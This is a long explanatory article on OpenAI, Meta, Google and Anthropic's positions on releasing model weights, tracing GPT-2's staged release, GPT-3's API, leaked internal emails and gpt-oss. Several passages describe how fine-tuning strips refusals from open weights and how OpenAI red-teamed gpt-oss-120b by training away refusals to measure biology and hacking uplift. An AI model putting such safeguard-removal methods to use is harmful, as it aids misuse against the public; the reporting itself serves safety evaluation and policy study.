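# Frontier AI developers' public positions on open weights since 2019

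## What does a developer give up when it releases a model's weights?

A large language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT, consists mostly of a long list of numbers. During training, the developer's computers adjust those numbers repeatedly until the model predicts text well. The final numbers are the model's weights, or parameters. Anyone with the weights and some fairly ordinary code to run them has the model. Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download, and others keep them on private servers and sell access.

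Four American companies are most prominent in the debate over releasing model weights: OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram; Google; and Anthropic, which was founded by former OpenAI employees in 2021 and makes the Claude models. All but Anthropic have changed their approach at least once since 2019.

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download and run. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights private, and customers use the model through a product such as a chatbot or through an API (application programming interface), a paid service that lets their software send requests to a model running on the developer's or a partner's machines. "Open-source" is a stricter term, meaning that the developer has also provided enough code, information about the training data and freedom of use for others to study, change and share the model. Hardly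 anyone uses the term that strictly. OpenAI kept the training data to itself when it published the weights of two models called gpt-oss in August 2025, but the main website for sharing models still called them open-source in Hugging Face's *Welcome GPT OSS, the new open-source model family from OpenAI!* (2025). *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), by Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser and an advocate of open AI, examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with the data recipe the strict definition requires. "Open-weight" is therefore the accurate term for nearly everything these companies call open.

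Two techniques come up often in the debate, fine-tuning and distillation. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model, usually on a much smaller set of examples. It can teach a model the vocabulary of tax law or remove its tendency to refuse dangerous requests. Distillation is training one model on the outputs of another. It needs only those outputs, so a rival can distil a closed model through its API. The companies now argue about this in Washington.

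### One task, done two ways

A law firm that wants a summary of every contract in its archive can use a closed model by opening an account and sending each contract over the internet to a data centre, where the model runs and returns a summary. The firm pays for each token (a short piece of text, often a word or part of one) it sends and receives. OpenAI sells its newest models this way. The OpenAI release list for September 2026 advertises GPT-6.1 Sol at one-fifth of the price per token of Astra, a stronger model. The developer can keep a record of the requests, refuse some of them, or change the model later.

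The firm downloads the weights once, as a very large set of files. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes a model with 816 billion parameters, which take up about 816 gigabytes at one byte each. Two Apple Mac Studio desktop computers, with up to 512 gigabytes of memory each, can hold it. The model uses only 42 billion of its parameters for any one token, so the computers read only a small part of the files at each step, which makes them fast enough to run it. The firm could then disconnect from the internet. The contracts would stay in the building, the firm would pay no per-token fee, and Meta would not have to know that the firm exists.

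The firm can also use the same weights through a hosting company such as Together AI or Fireworks AI, which runs them on its own servers and sells access through an API. This is as convenient as the closed arrangement, but the firm pays the host, and its contracts pass through the host's machines.

### What the developer loses

That middle route shows what happens to usage fees. Once any company can run the weights, hosts compete to sell the same model, and the price drifts towards the cost of the machines. The developer earns nothing unless its licence provides for a share. Meta's does so indirectly. *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed* (Lambert, 2026) explains that a company needs a separate agreement with Meta if it deploys Muse Spark Open and takes in more than $20 million a month across its whole business. Other developers of open models use similar terms to get a share of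 what hosts earn. Lambert adds that no court has tested the licence, and he expects many users to ignore it. A developer can therefore recover some of the money, mostly from companies large enough to justify a lawsuit.

A developer that releases a model's weights also loses the ability to monitor how the model is used. A company that runs its own API can notice that one customer keeps asking how to make a pathogen more contagious, or that thousands of accounts are collecting answers in a pattern that looks like distillation, and it can close those accounts. It can do neither when people run the weights on their own computers. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, a 2024 paper that set out much of the vocabulary of this debate, says that developers of closed models can "in theory" restrict or block malicious users. In practice, the developer has to spot the abuse and act on it,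 and a banned user can often sign up again under another name.

The technical difference between open and closed models matters most for safeguards. A closed model is usually trained to refuse certain requests, and separate filters on the developer's servers screen inputs and outputs. When someone finds a phrasing that gets past these protections, the developer can fix the filters for every user at once. Downloaded weights include only the trained refusals, which fine-tuning can remove. OpenAI acknowledged in its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) that after release, a determined attacker could retrain the models for harm and the company could neither add protections nor revoke access. Before release, it therefore fine-tuned the larger of the two models for biological, chemical and cyber misuse to see how dangerous an attacker could make it.

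Users remove safeguards from open-weight models. An update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) describes many such models that users had fine-tuned to perform harmful tasks or to stop refusing requests, and it rates the available countermeasures as immature. The more promising approach it mentions is to filter harmful topics out of the training data, which leaves less for an attacker to uncover. Meta gave Muse Spark Open additional safety training before release and recommends that users add their own guardrails, but careless or malicious users can ignore that recommendation.

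Finally, the developer gives up the power to withdraw the model, which makes its other losses permanent. After a US export control order of June 12, 2026, Anthropic disabled its most advanced models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, for all users, according to the news report *OpenAI launching most advanced GPT model after delaying release* (2026). Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) reports that they stayed offline for nearly three weeks. Had these been open-weight models, Anthropic could have deleted its own copies and asked Hugging Face to take down the download page, but every copy already downloaded would have kept working.

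A developer that keeps a model closed can still release its weights later, but it cannot withdraw them once they are out. That is a reason to wait even for a company that thinks release is probably fine. Waiting can make a release less useful, though, because models age quickly. Mozilla estimates that the best open models trail the best closed ones by about four months, so weights that a company holds back for a year may be worth little to anyone by the time it releases them. A model's capacity for harm fades more slowly than its commercial value. A model that could help someone make a weapon today could still help them in five years, unless defences have improved by then.

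How much a developer gives up by releasing weights also depends on what others have already published. If equally capable weights are available elsewhere, keeping one more set private protects revenue but stops very few attackers. Keeping weights private also doesn't guarantee control. *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, a joint letter that Google, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI and many smaller companies signed in July 2026, concedes that developers lose control of weights once they release them and that modified versions are hard to trace. But it argues that closed models also suffer breaches and misuse, and can fail in ways that outsiders can't detect.

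### What users gain

Users gain much of what the developer loses, most obviously through lower prices. According to Mozilla, the best open model in September 2026 scored three points below the closed leader on a general index of ability, at 60% of the price. Users also get some protection against later price rises. When the Chinese developer DeepSeek raised its list prices that August, more than doubling what it charged for output, customers of its open models could take the same weights to another host or run them in-house.

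Running open models in-house is harder than it sounds. In a survey that Mozilla conducted with the research firm SlashData, 79% of developers used open models and 71% used closed ones, with half using both. But open models reached production, meaning use in a working product, 12 percentage points less often than closed ones. Of about 1,400 respondents, 27% named the cost of hardware and computing as a problem, and 23% named the complexity of deployment. An API's price includes the provider's engineering work, which a company that downloads a model has to arrange itself.

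As the law firm's example shows, open weights offer privacy, but only to those who run the model themselves. They also offer control, because no supplier can alter the model, retire it or cut off access on short notice. A developer that can withdraw a dangerous model can also leave a paying business without its tools, as Anthropic's customers learned in June 2026, when the company withdrew access under government pressure.

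Researchers who have only API access to a model can study only its inputs and outputs. With the weights, they can also examine its internal workings, alter them, and repeat an experiment years later on exactly the same model. The signatories of the joint letter expect this research to produce better safeguards. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, doubts that it necessarily will. In Anthropic's *Our position on open-weights models*, which he published three days after the letter's date, he accepts that open weights widen access and give customers more control, but he thinks it at least as likely that broad access to powerful models will help attackers more than defenders. He gives the example of biology, where turning a virus into a weapon might be quick and defending against it would take years.

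### How open is open?

"Meta released its model" can describe very different acts, partly because models vary in size. Muse Glimmer, which Meta published in August 2026, has 30 billion parameters and runs on a home computer with a single consumer graphics card (Davison 2026, *Meta launches open AI model*). Muse Spark Open is 27 times as large. Anyone may download either, but far fewer people own the hardware to run the larger one, and those who don't must rent access to the model from a host.

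The gap between the released model and the developer's best is more revealing. Days before Muse Spark Open appeared, Meta unveiled Muse Wonder, a closed model that Lambert ranks behind only Anthropic's best on standard tests. He puts Muse Spark Open well below that level, behind the strongest Chinese open models, and thinks it was probably a safety-tuned copy of a version that Meta had already replaced. OpenAI did something similar in 2025. Goldman (2025) reports in *OpenAI launches its first open model in years* that the company published gpt-oss but withheld the methods behind its most advanced models, including GPT-5, which observers expected that same month. She cites Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis, who noted that OpenAI had built gpt-oss only from publicly known components, so the weights would reveal no trade secrets. A company that releases its second-best model forgoes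 the fees on that model but keeps selling its best one. This pattern was already present in 2024, when the US government's telecommunications agency, NTIA, listed Meta and Google among the developers that publish weights, "though not always their most advanced models".

The licence is the third variable. Meta's small model, Muse Glimmer, and gpt-oss both carry Apache 2.0, a standard software licence that lets anyone use, modify and sell the work without a fee. It was Meta's most permissive licence of the year. Meta gave Muse Spark Open, which hosts could profitably resell, a stricter custom licence like those of its earlier Llama models. Besides the revenue gate, this licence requires companies to display "Built with Muse" on their products and follow a list of acceptable uses. Its terms also cover the model's outputs and anything built from the model, so it is unclear whether a developer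 may safely train another model on its outputs.

### Words, releases and requests to governments

A company's position on open weights can be judged by what it says, what it releases, and what it asks governments to do. These often conflict. For example, Masnick (2026) reports on the technology site Techdirt that OpenAI and Google signed the July 2026 letter a few days late, after their absence had become news. Yet both companies still depend on selling closed models, as Axios observed at the time. Anthropic, which by then had released no open-weight model, refused to sign. Its chief executive nonetheless called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good" and said the company had never sought a ban. He asks for mandatory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, and tighter controls on chips and large-scale distillation.

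A company can, without hypocrisy, hold that others should be free to publish weights while it prefers to sell access to its own. Signing a statement commits it to little. Releasing weights means giving up the advantages described above and can't be undone, so releases are the best evidence of what a company is willing to do. They are poor evidence of why, because a developer that holds a model back because it is dangerous looks the same from outside as one that holds it back because it sells well. There is little evidence of motive except the company's own explanations, which it writes with customers, regulators and investors in mind. Requests to governments also show what rules a company wants for its competitors, since a law binds them too. A testing rule might burden an open developer far more than a closed one, but a company that publishes nothing may still want the freedom to publish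 later.

The date of a company's stated position matters as much as its source. In 2019, Google and Facebook (now Meta) routinely published the weights of language models such as BERT and RoBERTa, while OpenAI was releasing GPT-2 in stages. By October 2023, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), which graded ten developers, listed Meta among the few that released weights and OpenAI among those that offered only an API. The table gives each company's position at four points in time.

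| | 2019 | 2023 | Mid-2025 | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-2 released in stages | API only | gpt-oss open, best models closed | Backs open weights, sells closed models |
| Meta | Research models open | Llama open, custom licence | Llama open, future releases uncertain | Muse Spark open, Muse Wonder closed |
| Google | Research models open | Newest models closed | Gemma open, Gemini closed | Gemma open, Gemini closed |
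| Anthropic | Not yet founded | Closed | Closed | Closed, wants testing for all |

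## Why did OpenAI stop releasing its language models?

On 14 February 2019, OpenAI announced its language model GPT-2 but declined to release the full version. The model had 1.5 billion parameters, and OpenAI had trained it to predict the next word in text from eight million web pages. It could continue an opening line coherently for a page or more, though it sometimes made errors such as describing fires burning under water. OpenAI warned in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that people could use such a model to write misleading news, impersonate others online, or produce abuse, spam and phishing messages in bulk. It released a version with about a twelfth of the parameters and withheld the full model's weights, the training code and the data. Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, co-wrote the post.

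OpenAI called its decision to hold back the weights an experiment and admitted that it wasn't sure the decision was right. It knew that other researchers could reproduce the model and publish their copies, but holding back the weights would at first limit how many groups could do that and give the field some time to discuss what such systems might do. OpenAI also pointed to its charter from the previous year, in which it predicted that safety and security concerns would reduce its publishing. The idea went back almost to OpenAI's founding as a nonprofit in 2015. In a 2016 email, co-founder Ilya Sutskever wrote that it would make sense to become "less open" as the company got closer to building AI, and Elon Musk, another co-founder, replied "Yup", as Metz and Ghaffary reported in *OpenAI reveals emails showing Elon Musk backed its plans* (2024).

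### GPT-2 comes out in four sizes

Over the next nine months, OpenAI released progressively larger versions of GPT-2, about three months apart. The parameter counts given here are the later figures, which are slightly higher for the smaller versions than those in OpenAI's early posts.

| 2019 | Parameters | Published alongside |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | A technical paper and code for generating text |
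| May | 355 million | Sample outputs from all four sizes and part of the training text |
| August | 774 million | A first report on social impacts and a template contract for sharing models |
| November | 1.5 billion | A detector for GPT-2's text and an updated report |

OpenAI paused between releases to leave time to look for misuse of one version before the next came out. In May, it judged the 355-million-parameter version riskier than the smallest but much less risky than the largest, and thought many others could already train a comparable model. It also began giving the two unreleased versions to selected research partners.

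By August 2019, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and the chipmaker Nvidia had trained a model of the same kind with 8.3 billion parameters. Some developers followed OpenAI's lead and held back their own larger models, but this works only if nearly every developer does it. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), OpenAI's own study of the process, describes two student projects. Connor Leahy, at the Technical University of Munich, intended to publish his copy of GPT-2 but changed his mind after talking to other researchers. A group at Brown University published a similar model, partly to prove that it could.

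When OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model in November, other developers had already published larger ones. OpenAI said it was completing its original plan so that the field would have an example of a full staged release. By then its researchers had concluded that keeping GPT-2 secret would no longer work, because anyone motivated enough could rebuild it from public information.

### What OpenAI measured

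Sarah Kreps of Cornell University and her collaborator Miles McCain tested how credible people found GPT-2's news stories. Their prompt was the first sentence of a *New York Times* article about the seizure of a North Korean cargo ship. OpenAI generated 300 continuations with each of the three larger versions, and a program stripped out stray text such as advertisements. The researchers recruited 200 people per version on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. Each person read one story and rated how believable, accurate and clear it was, and the researchers combined the ratings into a score from 1 to 10.

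The mean score was 6.07 for the 355-million version, 6.72 for the 774-million version and 6.91 for the full model, but the difference between the two largest was not statistically significant. The stories were often bad. One reader complained that, according to the story, the United States and North Korea had fought two long nuclear wars. Several respondents suspected fake news, but none suggested that the author wasn't human.

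OpenAI said it was more inclined to release the full 1.5-billion-parameter model because its output was only slightly more credible than that of the 774-million version. That is a fair argument once the 774-million version is public, but it doesn't justify having published that version, which brought the bigger jump in credibility. The evidence OpenAI had when it published that version in August weighed against releasing it. In an earlier test by the same researchers, 72% of one group found hand-picked GPT-2 articles credible, compared with 83% for real *New York Times* articles. OpenAI released the model even though it said results like these made it "generally more cautious" about releasing language models.

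OpenAI also trained a detector that distinguished the full GPT-2 model's text from human text with about 95% accuracy. It tested its detectors on passages of 510 tokens, half from 5,000 human web pages and half from 5,000 GPT-2 outputs. In practice, 95% accuracy would produce many false alarms, because people wrote most of the text online in 2019. Suppose machines wrote 1% of forum posts and the detector was wrong 5% of the time on both kinds. Out of 10,000 posts, it would catch 95 of the 100 machine-written ones but also flag 495 human ones, so about five in six flags would be wrong. OpenAI thought a usable system might need accuracy of 99.9% or more.

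Text from larger models was also harder to detect. A simple detector that counted words and word pairs was right 88% of the time on text from the smallest GPT-2 and 74% on text from the largest, where guessing would score 50%. Detectors could do about as badly as guessing when the text was generated with a different method of choosing words from the one used in their training examples. OpenAI built its best detector by fine-tuning RoBERTa, whose weights Facebook had published, so another company's open release helped with detection. OpenAI published the detector too, accepting that this would also help people who wanted to evade it.

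OpenAI's staff looked for actual misuse by monitoring websites and anonymous forums with a history of spreading disinformation. They found people discussing how to abuse GPT-2, but most seemed to have little idea how to do it, and the discussion had died down by mid-May. They found no clear sharing of malicious code and no large-scale misuse. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged that forum monitoring can catch amateurs and perhaps small-time spammers but is unlikely to reveal what a state intelligence service is doing, and they knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2. The public also had only the smaller versions while OpenAI was watching, so the absence of misuse was weak evidence about the largest one.

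Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies, one of the four partners, fine-tuned GPT-2 separately on white supremacist, jihadist, Marxist-Leninist and anarchist texts. Each version produced propaganda that mostly kept to its ideology. GROVER, an existing detector, did much worse on this text than on ordinary GPT-2 output, although the sample was small. The experiment showed that a capable group could misuse the model. OpenAI published the finding and released the full model in the same month.

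The partners were not fully independent either. Under the standard contract, they had to show OpenAI any manuscript 30 days before submitting it and get written approval to publish, which OpenAI could refuse only on safety grounds. There is no sign that OpenAI refused anyone, and the partners' less reassuring findings were published.

The results on credibility and detection gave OpenAI reasons for caution as well as for release. The lack of visible misuse and the spread of copies probably mattered more. If others could rebuild the model, withholding it gained little time, and OpenAI had already withheld it for nine months.

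### What critics said

Much of the argument in 2019 was about how OpenAI had handled withholding GPT-2. The digital-rights group EFF left open whether the company should have withheld the model, but thought its release strategy could have been much better and warned against hinting at dangers without evidence. Others accused OpenAI of seeking publicity. In KDnuggets' *OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019), a former OpenAI intern discusses that charge and recalls searching an earlier system's output in late 2016 for a single plausible sentence. After that experience, the intern was shocked by GPT-2's story about English-speaking unicorns. The model was therefore a real advance, regardless of whether the press coverage was justified.

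*Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019), which the teaching organisation fast.ai published the day after the announcement, argued for release without claiming to settle the question. The online magazine The Gradient ran essays on both sides. One, *OpenAI*, asked the company to publish the model. Another, *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model*, defended the decision to withhold it. People had compared GPT-2 to Photoshop, which also made fakery easier and which society survived. The second essay argued in response that fake media had never been so easy to make and that people had never relied so heavily on social media for the truth.

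OpenAI had no language model on sale in 2019, and keeping GPT-2 private brought in no usage fees. Neither side of the debate was arguing mainly about money. OpenAI's stated reason for withholding a model is therefore easiest to believe in the case of GPT-2, although the company may have enjoyed the attention.

### GPT-3 goes on sale

OpenAI never released the weights of GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2. Instead, in June 2020, the company opened an API, at first to a limited group of customers. The Next Web's *OpenAI to sell its headline-grabbing text generator as an API* (2020) pointed out that the company had withheld its last text generator for fear of misuse but now wanted to sell the technology to businesses.

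OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons for offering its models through an API instead of open-sourcing them. First, sales would help pay for its research, safety and policy work. Second, the models were so large and expensive to run that only big companies could have used the weights, whereas smaller firms could afford an API. Third, OpenAI could not predict how people would use the models, and an API would let it cut off harmful uses, which it could not do once the weights were published.

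Revenue is a commercial reason for keeping the weights private, even if some of the money went to safety work, and control is a safety reason. The argument about access is neither, and it explains only why OpenAI offered an API, not why it withheld the weights. At two bytes per parameter, GPT-3 takes up about 350 gigabytes, far more than a single graphics card could hold at the time, so small firms did need someone to run it for them. But OpenAI could have published the weights and sold an API as well, which would have given small firms a choice of hosts, as they have with open models today.

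OpenAI did act on its stated safety concerns. Customers had to pass a review before launching an application, and staff asked what it was for, who would use it, how open-ended it was and how its developer would deal with misuse. They were especially wary of applications that let people generate unlimited text on any subject. OpenAI turned away some paying business under these rules, which a company that cared only about sales would have had less reason to write.

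Keeping the weights private also protected OpenAI's income, so the company never had to choose between safety and revenue. It had set aside its safety concerns about GPT-2 after nine months without visible misuse, but it announced no similar schedule for GPT-3. OpenAI later told NTIA that GPT-3 was much more capable than any earlier language model on every benchmark, which is a respectable reason for treating the two differently. But a safety concern that time and evidence can settle should eventually lead to a release, while a commercial interest in secrecy lasts as long as the model sells.

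### Microsoft's money

The commercial interest grew when Microsoft became involved. In July 2019, between the second and third GPT-2 releases, Microsoft agreed to invest $1 billion in OpenAI. The most detailed account of the terms comes from a court filing by lawyers for Elon Musk, who sued OpenAI in 2024 for abandoning its nonprofit mission. *'Sideshow' concerns and billionaire dreams* (Heath, 2026) quotes the filing at length. According to the filing, Microsoft's board first approved $2 billion, then settled on half, hoping that a smaller sum would "press OpenAI to commercialize". Microsoft could earn up to 20 times its investment and received a licence to one OpenAI model.

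Microsoft also provided computing power. TechTalks reported that in May 2020 the company announced one of the world's five most powerful supercomputers, built with OpenAI and exclusively for it. In September 2020, OpenAI (2020) said it had agreed to license GPT-3 to Microsoft for Microsoft's own products, and that this would not affect customers of the API. If OpenAI had published the weights on permissive terms, Microsoft could have downloaded GPT-3 and would have had no reason to pay for a licence.

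Musk's lawyers describe a second deal in March 2021, which neither company announced. Microsoft invested another $2 billion, with returns capped at six times that amount. Its rights expanded from one model to any that OpenAI developed during the agreement, except artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people in all areas. The companies agreed to share revenue from the resulting products. Three months later, Microsoft's subsidiary GitHub launched Copilot, a programming assistant that used OpenAI's technology. According to the filing, Microsoft also told Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that OpenAI needed to generate $100 million in revenue before Microsoft would commit its next $10 billion.

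Musk's lawyers chose these details to argue that Microsoft had turned a charity into a business, so they may not give the full picture. OpenAI published the two largest versions of GPT-2 after the 2019 investment, so Microsoft's money did not end open releases at once. But GPT-3 had far more commercial value than GPT-2. By 2021, releasing it would have meant giving away a model that OpenAI had licensed to its largest investor, with shared revenue at stake. That could have influenced OpenAI's decision to keep its models closed even if nobody ordered it to.

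### GPT-4 and the case against openness

With GPT-4, in March 2023, OpenAI went further and stopped disclosing how it had built the model. The GPT-4 technical report left out the model's size, hardware, training data and training method, though OpenAI had published GPT-3's parameter count and a paper on its training. OpenAI cited the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large models as its reasons.

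Competition easily explains this kind of secrecy, since rivals could have used the details to catch up. Safety explains it less directly, because knowing how many parameters GPT-4 has wouldn't help someone write phishing emails. The details would mostly help other developers build a similar model, so the safety argument has to be that slowing them down is good for the world, because they may be less careful or because the whole field is moving too fast. That may be true, but a company with no interest in safety would also want to slow its rivals down.

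Sutskever, by then chief scientist, told The Verge that month that OpenAI had been wrong to share its research so openly in its early years. He expected AI to become so powerful that open-sourcing it would be a bad idea. He said competition was the more important reason for secrecy at the time, but safety would matter more as models improved. Musk's lawsuit later alleged that the secrecy around GPT-4 was commercial and had nothing to do with safety, The Decoder reported. Sutskever's account largely supports the claim that the motive was commercial in 2023, though he also cited safety.

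### What OpenAI's leaders wrote in private

The same lawsuit made some of OpenAI's internal messages public. The most relevant date from 2022, when OpenAI was worried about a start-up called Stability AI. That year Stability launched Stable Diffusion, a model that generates images, and planned to offer it as a hosted service before publishing the weights. According to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), the weights leaked 12 days after the hosted version appeared. Stability then published them.

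On 1 October 2022, Altman emailed OpenAI's board proposing to build a language model about as capable as GPT-3 that could run on consumer hardware, and to release it soon, "before Stability or someone else does". He thought this would discourage others from releasing similarly powerful models and make it "harder for new efforts to get funded", presumably because investors are reluctant to back a company when a better-known one gives away a similar product.

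Willison (2026) quotes the email up to this point on his blog, and that excerpt is entirely about rivals. *Anthropic and Dario Amodei* (2026), an issue of the Internal Tech Emails newsletter, which reprints court documents, has a longer text in which Altman also discusses safety. He believed OpenAI could make a "more aligned model" than others would release, meaning one that behaves more as its makers intend. Two and a half years after GPT-3, he also did not think a model of that level posed "much real risk". He ended by asking whether anyone objected.

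Sutskever also discussed Stability with Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, in messages that Heath published. Sutskever worried that OpenAI was treating open source as a "side show" and not going far enough to "really hurt stability". Murati thought OpenAI was missing a chance to set standards for a fast-growing group of developers. She thought getting its technology to as many people as possible would help it keep its lead and reduce competition in the long term. But she disliked the idea of rushing something out within a couple of weeks because Stability was about to open-source a similar model, and said this was not in line with her motivations. Neither named the model.

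These messages are good evidence that in 2022 three of OpenAI's most senior people saw open release as a way to compete, and that Altman was willing to use it to keep new companies from raising money. In public, OpenAI had presented the choice as one between sharing its technology and controlling its risks. If Altman meant what he wrote in the email, then by October 2022 the danger of misuse was no longer a strong reason to keep a model of GPT-3's level private. OpenAI still didn't release GPT-3's weights, most likely because the model was still earning money or because releasing an ageing model wasn't worth anyone's time.

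They are much weaker evidence about 2019 and 2020. A risk that seemed serious when GPT-3 was new could have looked small two years later, after many people had used the model and other developers had built similar ones. This evidence also doesn't contradict what Sutskever said in 2023. He could consistently favour giving away a model at GPT-3's level and oppose giving away much stronger ones.

Musk's lawyers also wanted messages that made OpenAI look greedy, and a few lines about hurting a competitor served them better than a long discussion of spam. If such discussions exist, the lawyers may simply have left them out. OpenAI complained about this selection during the case. In *The truth Elon left out*, it reprinted longer extracts from internal notes and marked in blue the parts that Musk's side had quoted, to show their context. OpenAI was selective too. It published the "less open" email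 in 2024 because Musk's "Yup" helped its defence. The messages seem genuine, and people tend to write more frankly to colleagues than to the public, but nobody outside the company can say how typical these messages are. The court didn't settle the question of motive either, because the trial ended in May 2026 on procedural grounds, according to Axios' *In Musk v. Altman trial, the entire AI industry lost* (2026).

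OpenAI did not carry out Altman's plan. It launched ChatGPT in November 2022, less than two months after his email. ChatGPT's instant success may have made a free model seem less urgent, though that is a guess. OpenAI did not publish the weights of another language model until gpt-oss, almost three years after ChatGPT's launch.

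## Why did OpenAI return to open weights in 2025?

OpenAI's return to open weights began with R1, a reasoning model whose weights the Chinese developer DeepSeek published on 20 January 2025. A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, which helps a great deal with mathematics and programming. OpenAI had started selling its first such model, o1, only four months earlier. R1 came close to o1 on the usual tests, its licence allowed commercial use, and Goldman notes that it reasoned at a much lower cost. A week later, Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion of its market value in a day, as investors began to doubt that good AI would need so many chips.

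OpenAI was charging by the token for reasoning, and any hosting company could now undercut it with a similar model. Other Chinese developers, including Alibaba (maker of Qwen) and Moonshot AI (maker of Kimi), soon published reasoning models too.

On 31 January, Sam Altman and several colleagues answered questions on Reddit, and someone asked about releasing model weights. Altman replied, in a comment reproduced by Willison, that OpenAI was discussing the idea and that he personally thought the company had been "on the wrong side of history" and needed a different open-source strategy. He added that not everyone at OpenAI agreed and that it wasn't the company's highest priority. Without those caveats, his opinion sounds like an official admission of error.

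Altman didn't explain what had been wrong. He may have meant that OpenAI owed the public more openness, or only that developers were moving to models OpenAI didn't make. The timing suggests he was worried about losing developers, as does his 2022 proposal to release an open model before Stability AI could.

### From March to August

Altman announced an open model at the end of March. Willison (2025) quotes Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer, promising it "in the coming months". The company aimed to release it before the end of June but postponed twice. In June, according to The Decoder, Altman said the research team had made unexpected progress and needed more time. In July, OpenAI postponed the release indefinitely over safety concerns, according to heise online's *OpenAI publishes new open models*. Altman said the company wanted to run more tests in high-risk areas.

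OpenAI tested gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b before publishing them together on 5 August 2025. With GPT-2, it had released one size at a time and looked for misuse between releases.

### What OpenAI published

| | gpt-oss-120b | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 117 billion | 21 billion |
| Parameters used for each token | 5.1 billion | 3.6 billion |
| Size of the files | 65 gigabytes | 14 gigabytes |
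| Memory needed | 80 gigabytes | 16 gigabytes |
| Closest paid OpenAI model | o4-mini | o3-mini |

The larger model fits on a single data-centre graphics card and the smaller one on a good laptop. Two design choices make this possible. Each layer of the larger model contains 128 small subnetworks, called experts, but the model uses only four of them for each token, so it needs far less computation than its size suggests. OpenAI also compressed most of the weights to a little over four bits each, about a quarter of the usual size.

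OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025) claimed that the larger of the two models, gpt-oss-120b, matched or beat o4-mini, one of the company's cheaper paid reasoning models, on competition programming, general problem solving and the use of software tools. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) makes the slightly more modest claim that the model "approaches" o4-mini. On the 2025 AIME, a hard American school mathematics competition, the larger model solved 92.5% of the problems without tools and the smaller one 91.7%.

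The gpt-oss models are less accurate than o4-mini on factual questions. On SimpleQA, a set of about 4,000 short questions, the larger model answered 17% correctly and 78% wrongly without web access, compared with 23% and 75% for o4-mini. OpenAI expected this, since a smaller model has less room to store facts. Both gpt-oss models were also worse than o4-mini at following a developer's instructions when a user tried to override them. That weakness matters more in an open model, which runs without OpenAI's own filters.

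OpenAI gave away a model similar to o4-mini, which it was still selling. But two days later it launched GPT-5, which replaced o4-mini in ChatGPT.

The company kept its training code private as well as its training data. It described the data only in general terms, as trillions of tokens of text with an emphasis on science, programming and general knowledge. It disclosed more about the architecture. The model card describes the routing mechanism, which chooses the experts for each token and is a standard design, although Goldman reported that OpenAI had left it out. The valuable secrets were probably in the later stage of training that teaches a model to reason. OpenAI said only that this stage used techniques similar to those behind o3, its strongest reasoning model before GPT-5.

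Altman called gpt-oss the result of billions of dollars of research. The final training run for the larger model was much cheaper, taking 2.1 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips, which would cost roughly $4 million at a rental price of $2 an hour. That estimate excludes salaries, failed experiments and the work on earlier models that OpenAI had learned from, but OpenAI had already paid for those.

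### How dangerous could an attacker make it?

Before gpt-oss, developers who released open weights usually reported how often the model refused dangerous requests. But Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, point out that an attacker can train the refusals away. The researchers, all at OpenAI, therefore tried to make gpt-oss-120b as dangerous as they could and tested the result.

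OpenAI judged the results against its Preparedness Framework, an internal policy that sorts dangerous abilities into levels. A model reaches the High level in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. OpenAI asked whether an attacker could fine-tune gpt-oss-120b to reach that level in biology or hacking, and whether the release would significantly advance what open models could already do in biology. It set no numerical threshold for "significant". Wallace and colleagues say their findings contributed to the release decision, which also took into account other factors such as available safeguards.

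The imagined attacker had technical skill, good training software and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but could not build a comparable model from scratch. OpenAI simulated this attacker using its own training system, which was probably better than anything an outsider had. It first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests until the model almost never refused. Then it trained one version further on biology and another on hacking, and published neither.

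The biology tests mostly used harmless questions about skills that a weapon-maker would also need. The model card gives human scores for comparison.

| Test | What it measures | Human score | Fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-form questions | Written answers about the stages of creating a biological threat | About 20% (experts) | Above |
| Tacit knowledge | Multiple-choice questions on know-how that people rarely write down | 63% (strong expert), 80% (expert consensus) | Between the two |
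| Virology troubleshooting | Problems in virus experiments | 40% (average) | Above |
| ProtocolQA | Finding the mistake in a published lab procedure | 42% (median expert) | Below |
| TroubleshootingBench | Finding the mistake in an unpublished lab procedure | 36.4% (strong expert) | Below |

The model was good at answering questions but bad at working out why an experiment had failed. OpenAI's conclusion that it fell short of the High threshold depends heavily on that weakness. It is reasonable to consider this weakness because a novice with a good textbook answer still has to get the procedure to work, but weaknesses of this kind tend to disappear as models improve.

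The hacking version improved much less. Wallace and colleagues trained it on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, puzzles in which the solver has to break into a program or a cipher to find hidden text. On professional-level challenges it had not seen, it scored three percentage points below o3. The researchers also tested models on five simulated computer networks, where an attacker has to chain several steps together, and none of the models, including o3, could complete any of the five unaided. The hacking version often failed because it managed its time badly, misused its tools or abandoned a promising approach. Removing refusals could not improve its results, because gpt-oss had never refused these tasks.

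OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the work and concluded that even the fine-tuned model did not reach High in either area.

### The comparison with Chinese models

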